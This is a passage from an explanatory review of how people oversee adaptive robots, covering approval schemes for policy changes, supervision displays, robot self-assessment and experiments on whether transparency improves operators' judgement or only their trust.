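Another option is to simulate how the robot learns. A simulator can run the robot through forty quiet nights, let it adapt, and then put it in a crowded corridor. The maritime project mentioned above does something similar for ships. It searches for routes that should trigger an adaptation, so that engineers can test whether the loop plans and checks the adaptation properly. A manager could watch several simulations before choosing a bound, and move the bound if one ended badly. Each simulation shows only one possible future, though, and the robot may learn something different in the real corridor.

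Once the robot proposes a specific change, the display can compare the old policy with the new one. Two behaviour maps, or one map of their differences, would show where the change has an effect. The comparison should include situations that the change was not meant to affect. Larsen and colleagues point to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. For example, a robot that learns to brake on wet floors may get worse at passing gurneys on dry ones.

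### When to ask for approval

Fisher and colleagues describe PACT, a scale from aerospace that sorts systems by how much they do without a person. It was made for single actions, but its upper levels also fit changes to a policy.

| Arrangement | What happens | A change it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The change waits until a person approves it | Passing closer to people |
| Veto | The change goes ahead unless a person objects | A new route through public corridors |
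| Notice | The change goes ahead and the robot informs a person | Lower speed on a wet floor |

A veto gives people less control than it seems to, because the robot treats an unread message as approval. It is acceptable only for changes that the hospital could tolerate for a few days and then reverse. If the robot needs consent instead, it keeps the old policy until someone approves the new one. Requiring consent is the right default for anything that affects people's safety, but the old policy may also be unsuitable if the floor or the load has changed. In that case, the robot needs a cautious fallback, such as driving slowly or waiting in a safe place.

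Asking the manager to approve every change would not solve the problem. If ten robots each propose two changes a day and one change in twenty is bad, the manager has to find, on average, one bad change among twenty every day. People in the capture-the-flag study approved faulty rules too readily even though they had much less to read. Grouping similar requests and applying harmless changes without asking would leave the manager fewer requests to check closely.

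Changes that seem safe, such as lowering a robot's speed, can still cause problems. A robot that slows from 0.9 to 0.3 metres a second takes 200 seconds instead of 67 to clear a 60-metre corridor, and may block a bed on its way to surgery. A better test is whether the change keeps every behaviour measure within the range a person has already approved. The robot should ask a person if any measure leaves that range, if the change affects a limit that protects people, or if the check relied on an assumption that nobody has confirmed on the real floor.

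A request should give the manager the robot's reason for the change, the situations in which its behaviour would differ most, how common those situations are and how many earlier proposals failed the checks. It should also come at a suitable time, since the dispatcher in the Freiburg simulation showed how easily a robot's requests can reach staff who are already busy. If the manager refuses, the robot has to return to the last approved policy, so it must keep a complete copy of that policy, not just a record of the changes.

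## Supervising a running robot, and whether displays improve oversight

After a policy has been approved, someone still has to watch the robot at work. At the hospital, this might be a supervisor with ten delivery robots on one screen. The supervisor has nothing to do for most of a shift, and then one robot stops in front of an occupied bed while another drives off without its specimen. A live display should help the supervisor notice these problems early and leave the other eight robots alone.

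### Current priorities

A robot standing still in the lift lobby may be waiting for the lift, keeping its distance from a visitor, or lost. These cases look the same from outside but call for different responses. The simplest live display therefore shows which goal the robot is pursuing.

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, built such a display for a small tracked robot that searches a room for people. Its program contains six "drives", including roaming, avoiding obstacles, checking whether a warm object is a person, and sleeping to save battery. Each drive has a priority and a condition that activates it. For example, the robot roams until its sensors register a nearby obstacle, at which point the avoidance drive takes over and the robot reverses and turns. Whenever part of the plan starts, succeeds or fails, the robot sends a message over Wi-Fi and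 the screen highlights that part.

The highlighting is reliable because it comes directly from the program that chooses the actions. However, it requires a program with separate, named parts. A neural network that turns camera images into movements has no such parts, so a designer would have to train another program to label what the network is doing, and the labels could be wrong.

### Distance from each limit

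A display can also show how close the robot is to breaking each limit, using the same margins as the STL robustness score. These margins come in different units, so a designer could convert each one into the time left before the robot reaches the limit. In this invented example, the robot drives at 0.9 metres a second towards a person walking at 1.2 metres a second.

| Limit | Current value | Margin | Time left |
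|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 metres from people | 1.6 metres | 0.8 metres | 0.4 seconds |
| Delivery within ten minutes | Arrival expected after nine minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute if the robot stands still |
| No new delivery below 25% battery | 40%, falling by 0.5 points a minute | 15 points | 30 minutes |

Nobody can read a number and press a stop button in 0.4 seconds, so the robot must enforce its own distance limit. For limits like this, a count of recent close passes would help the supervisor more than the live margin. The other two margins leave the supervisor time to make a decision, such as sending a porter to collect the specimen.

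### Ecological interface design

Many control stations imitate a cockpit and show raw values such as speed and battery charge, which leaves the operator to work out what the vehicle can still do. Ecological interfaces show these possibilities directly. TU Delft's *About our Research* describes safe flight in terms of the aircraft's performance limits and outside hazards such as weather and terrain. A constraint-based screen shows these limits and hazards together.

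For the hospital robot in the table, a battery gauge would read 40%. The robot has 30 minutes left, enough to travel 1,620 metres at 54 metres a minute, so the screen could shade every place it can reach and return from within that distance. If a rough floor raised the battery drain to 0.75 points a minute, this distance would shrink to 1,080 metres, and the supervisor would see a distant ward drop out of the shaded area without doing any arithmetic. The shading would be correct even if no designer had foreseen the rough floor, provided the robot measured the drain accurately.

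*An Ecological Approach to the Supervisory Control of UAV Swarms* (Fuchs, Borst and colleagues, 2015) applies this approach to a ground station for four surveillance drones. The screen shows the drones' predicted coverage and range. In a preliminary study, ten people used it to control all four drones and resolve failures during the mission. *Ecological Interface for Collaboration of Multiple UAVs in Remote Areas* also reports a preliminary study in which operators managed their task. These results show that people can work with such screens, but not that they catch more failures than with conventional instruments.

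*Design and evaluation of a constraint-based head-up display for helicopter obstacle avoidance* made a more direct comparison by having twelve helicopter pilots fly at low altitude in a simulator with a constraint-based display or a conventional one that gave advice. The displays had no significant effect on objective measures of performance. With only twelve pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it gives no reason to assume one.

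### The robot's estimate of its own success

In competence self-assessment, the robot estimates how likely it is to complete a task or to be right about what it has detected. A supervisor of ten robots could then focus on those with low estimates.

*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) uses the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 to show why human supervisors need alerts. The car detected a woman six seconds before it hit her, but classified her first as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. It recognised that it needed to brake urgently only 1.3 seconds before the impact. Uber had not enabled emergency braking in these circumstances and had not designed the system to alert the person behind the wheel. A warning triggered by the changing classifications might have given that person several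 seconds to react.

Abraham and colleagues propose a system for search-and-rescue drones that estimates its reliability in two ways. It repeats a prediction with parts of its neural network randomly switched off and measures how much the answers vary. It also compares current conditions with those in its training data, because a network trained only in good visibility can make wrong predictions with high confidence in snow. If a drone detects a possible victim with a confidence of 0.43, for example, and its estimated reliability is low, it requests confirmation before abandoning its search to follow that person, but it can act without asking when its estimated reliability is high.

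One difficulty is the number of false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 deliveries are going to fail, and the robots flag 90% of these but also 10% of the others. The supervisor gets 18 justified warnings and 98 needless ones. With Freiburg's 360 transport requests a day, staff would get about 42 warnings a day, 35 of them needless, and would probably begin to dismiss them. If several drones raise alerts at once, Abraham and colleagues would let some act on their best judgement until the operator is free, but these are just the cases where that judgement is least reliable.

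Abraham and colleagues left the full implementation for later, so their paper doesn't show whether people would oversee the drones better. Supervisors may also need more information than a single percentage. In the online study by Sheidlower and colleagues, 31 participants wanted to know more about the task or thought about how hard it would be for the robot, and 13 wanted real success rates or failure cases for that task. With an estimate such as "60%, wet floor", the supervisor could at least check whether the floor is wet.

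### Measuring oversight

Researchers can measure several parts of oversight, but each measure can mislead when used alone.

| Measure | What researchers record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Whether people know what the robot will do next | Someone may foresee a failure and still not act |
| Failures caught | Share of bad runs that people stop | Stopping every run gives a perfect score |
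| Needless stops | Share of good runs that people stop | Never stopping a run gives a perfect score |
| Time | Seconds until a correct decision | People may be fast because they no longer check |
| Workload | Ratings of effort, or performance on a second task | Low effort may mean little attention |

The sensitivity $d'$ from the headset collision experiment combines failures caught, $H$, with needless stops, $F$. Suppose a supervisor stops 80% of bad runs and 10% of good ones. After the hospital installs a new display, the same supervisor stops 60% of bad runs and 3% of good ones. The sensitivity is 2.12 before the change and 2.13 after it, so the supervisor distinguishes bad runs from good ones no better than before. A second number, the criterion $c$, reveals what has changed:

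$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

A higher $c$ means a person is more reluctant to stop the robot. In this example, the display raises $c$ from 0.22 to 0.81, making the supervisor more trusting without improving their judgement.

The effect of this change is easiest to see in numbers of runs. Suppose 100 out of 2,000 deliveries are bad.

| | Old display | New display | No supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
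| Bad runs stopped | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Bad runs missed | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Good runs stopped | 190 | 57 | 0 |
| Runs handled correctly | 89.5% | 95.2% | 95.0% |

The new display clearly raises the share of runs handled correctly, but the hospital could get almost the same share by removing the supervisor. The display prevents 133 needless stops and lets 20 more bad runs through, so it is worthwhile only if a missed bad run does less harm than about seven needless stops. That may be true if a bad run means a late delivery, but it is very unlikely if a bad run means a collision with a patient.

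### Understanding and acting

Wortham and colleagues tested whether their display of the robot's drives helped people understand the robot. In one experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot, half of them with the display. In another, 55 visitors to a science centre watched the real robot with the display switched on or off. Participants answered questions about what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the answers from 0 to 6.

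| Average accuracy, out of 6 | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Real robot | 1.89 | 3.52 |

Both improvements were significant and large, and nobody had explained the display to the participants. Some of the gain may come from participants reading answers off the screen, since it named the drives the questions were about. Many people still misunderstood the robot. One participant with a science or engineering background suspected it was mapping the area and might throw something into a bucket. At the science centre, 89% of those with the display said they understood what the robot was trying to do, compared with 50% of those without it. However, their average score of 3.52 suggests that some overestimated their understanding. No one had to predict a mistake or stop the robot, so the experiments don't show whether the display improved oversight.

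*Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency* (Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people worked better with a robot when they could see how it made decisions. Online participants had 30 minutes to teach a simulated robot three areas of a flat by leading it around and typing commands. A live display showed the current sensor values and coloured each condition for an action green if it was met and red if it wasn't. Some participants also completed a tutorial in which they programmed the robot's behaviour.

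| Group | People | Taught all three areas |
|---|---|---|
| Neither display nor tutorial | 20 | 65% |
| Live display | 21 | 81% |
| Tutorial | 20 | 60% |
| Both | 20 | 60% |

The live display did not significantly raise scores on a multiple-choice test about the robot. The group that saw only the display completed the task most often, but this could easily be chance. Across all groups, 71% of participants who saw the display completed the task, compared with 63% of those who did not see it.

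People who completed the task knew more about the robot on average, which Hindemith and colleagues interpret as evidence that knowledge improves the interaction. But the tutorial raised test scores without helping people complete the task. Of the 18 participants who failed to teach the robot even one area, 14 had been assigned the tutorial. Some took too long over the programming or never finished it. People can apparently learn how a robot's program is organised without learning what to do when the robot stops following them.

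### Reasons behind a recommendation

Experiments on military vehicles come closer to measuring oversight, because participants have to accept or reject a program's advice, some of which is wrong. Researchers in this field call a display more transparent if it shows more of the reasoning behind the advice, its expected results or its uncertainty.

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had 60 people supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for hostile targets. A program called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three half-hour missions. Six of these were wrong, and participants could work this out from their commander's messages. One group saw only the suggestion, another also saw a reason for it, and a third saw the suggestion, the reason and how many hours old the underlying information was.

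| Display | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | Good suggestions rejected, of 12 | Approximate $d'$ | Trust, 12 to 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.4 | 58.6 |
| With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.2 | 54.4 |
| With reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.7 | 61.6 |

The approximate $d'$ values follow from the group averages in the table. People who saw a reason accepted about a third as many wrong suggestions as people who saw only the suggestion, and rejected hardly any more good ones. Showing a reason improved judgement, and this is some of the best evidence that a display can improve oversight.

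Adding the age of the information undid much of this benefit. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since participants may not have known what to conclude from a report that was four hours old. So a supervision screen should probably not show the age of its data unless staff have learned what to do when the data are out of date.

People made the best decisions with the display that showed the reason alone, but they gave it the lowest ratings. Trust was significantly lower with this display than with the one that also showed the age of the information, and its usability ratings were the lowest by a significant margin.

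In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also gave participants information about the alternative route. This time, the reasons made little difference to how readily people accepted wrong suggestions. Reasons may be most useful when people have no other way to check the advice. If so, they would be more useful to a fleet supervisor who can't see the corridor than to a nurse standing in it.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports a more favourable result. Participants chose between two plans for a group of vehicles, using displays with three levels of transparency, and the program's advice was wrong in three of eight missions. Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. A display can therefore increase people's trust and also improve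 their decisions.

Later studies in this line of research added information about uncertainty to the display. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), performance improved when the interface showed uncertainty, but usability appeared to fall. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that showing uncertainty did not raise trust any further. Showing uncertainty thus doesn't always do harm, although showing the age of the information did in the convoy experiment. A systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, concludes that people perform better when a program gives reasons for its proposals, and that a well-designed display need not add to their workload. It also notes that results vary with the task, the type of program and the amount of information.

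### When detail leads to more agreement

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) shows that better average performance can hide over-reliance. Students chose one of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. A program called the Recommender gave them advice that was right 80% of the time. The plain display showed how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. The detailed display also showed how it had calculated each vehicle's score.

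A careful participant could have caught the errors by checking the graph in the detailed display. If the Recommender had overlooked rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph.

In the first experiment, with 73 students, participants accepted 88% of good advice with the plain display and 92% with the detailed one. They rejected wrong advice slightly less often with the detailed display, but the difference was not significant. Sensitivity did not change significantly, but the tendency to go along with the program increased significantly. The criterion, expressed as reluctance to intervene, rose from 0.30 to 0.48. This is the same kind of change as in the hospital supervisor example, but smaller.

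A second experiment, with 88 students, also found no significant overall difference in sensitivity. Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled both experiments with four earlier ones of their own. Across all six, the detailed display increased sensitivity, trust and perceived usability, and reduced decision time and workload. Sensitivity rose because participants accepted good advice more often, but they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice, and their bias towards agreeing grew.

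Even $d'$ can overstate safety. Suppose a supervisor stops 70% of bad runs with either of two displays, but needless stops fall from 12% of good runs with the first to 8% with the second. Then $d'$ rises from 1.7 to 1.9 because the supervisor is better at telling good runs from bad ones. The hospital gets more deliveries, but just as many bad runs get through. A study should therefore report the share of bad runs stopped and the share of good runs stopped, as well as $d'$.

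Tatasciore and colleagues hoped people would study the details more carefully if they could choose when to see them. Participants opened the detailed display on only 41% of missions, and about a fifth never opened it. Having the choice did not improve their decisions compared with either fixed display. In the first experiment, they opened it more often for missions that looked difficult, but not significantly more often for missions marked as high-risk, even though mistakes on those cost them more of their bonus. Designers should make warnings about people's safety visible without requiring a button press.

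Not all evidence points towards over-reliance. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust that came mainly from the swarm's reliability led people to rely on the swarm more, while trust that came from transparency led to more correct rejections. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the more transparent display cut the time taken to make correct decisions from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and slightly reduced workload. It had no significant effect on trust, which depended on the program's reliability.

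These results are compatible if the benefit depends on what people do with the extra information. A supervisor can check a single reason, such as "blocked corridor ahead", against a camera image or a message from the ward. Three graphs full of calculations can instead lead the supervisor to think the program has already done the checking. The experiments can't confirm this explanation because they differ in too many other ways, including the task, the participants and the amount of information in the simplest display.

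### Household robots

Recent studies of household robots mostly show that people like to see what the robot plans to do. In *SHRIMP* (2026), people gave a robot household tasks such as setting a table. They rated the system as significantly more transparent when they could see and edit its planned steps than when they couldn't see them. Some compared the steps with their own instructions and found where the robot had interpreted them differently, which is a useful check before the robot moves. But because people could edit the plan whenever they could see it, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the display.

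*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) studied robots that share control with a person holding a joystick. The robot infers which object the person wants and helps to reach it, and the interface can show this guess or say it aloud. Of 25 participants, 88% preferred an interface with feedback to one without it, for both shelving and sorting items. They may have preferred it simply because it is pleasant to know what the robot is trying to do, so the preference does not mean that they noticed wrong guesses sooner.

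A robot in the home may also give its user wrong information. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examined how people respond when a family healthcare robot, at different levels of transparency and sociability, contradicts a person's memory. It stresses the need to reduce overtrust in such robots. But its participants responded to a video, so people who depend on a robot for their medicines every day may react differently.

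### From experiments to real shifts

Some parts of supervision are easier in experiments than at work. The advice was wrong in 20% of missions with the Recommender, in a third of RoboLeader's suggestions, and in 38% of missions in Mercado and colleagues' study. If a hospital robot gets one delivery in a hundred wrong, its supervisor will see far fewer mistakes and may stop looking for them. Researchers also tell participants to expect errors, as Tatasciore and colleagues did, and test them for a few hours at most. People may catch a larger share of failures in a study than they would after six uneventful months at work.

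Short training can instead make a display look less useful than it is. In the second Recommender experiment, the detailed display did not change sensitivity in the first block of missions but significantly increased it in the last. Students may have needed practice before they could use the graphs. Hospital staff who work with the same screen every day might benefit more from it, though they might also develop a habit of agreeing.

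A heavy workload could cancel out the benefits of displays. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes simulated surveillance missions in which one operator controlled four vehicles. The operator's workload exceeded the acceptable level for most of the mission, and performance suffered, especially when the operator had to communicate. The paper also reviews studies in which people neglected monitoring when unrelated work piled up. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, transparency does not seem to offset the effects of other tasks or severe time pressure. A supervisor busy with many robots and other tasks may never read the kind of reason that helped people in the convoy experiment.

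Too little work is also a problem. Wright and colleagues excluded three people from the convoy experiment because they fell asleep. Excluding them makes sense when comparing displays, but a supervisor falling asleep on a night shift would be one of the failures the hospital most needs to prevent.

*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) quotes the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley as saying that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisors are to know what is going on and be able to take over. The paper's own review of 42 papers on robots whose independence changes during operation found no qualitative evidence about people's experiences with such robots. Interviews and observations on a ward could show whether staff look at a display at all, which an experiment that seats people in front of a screen cannot show.
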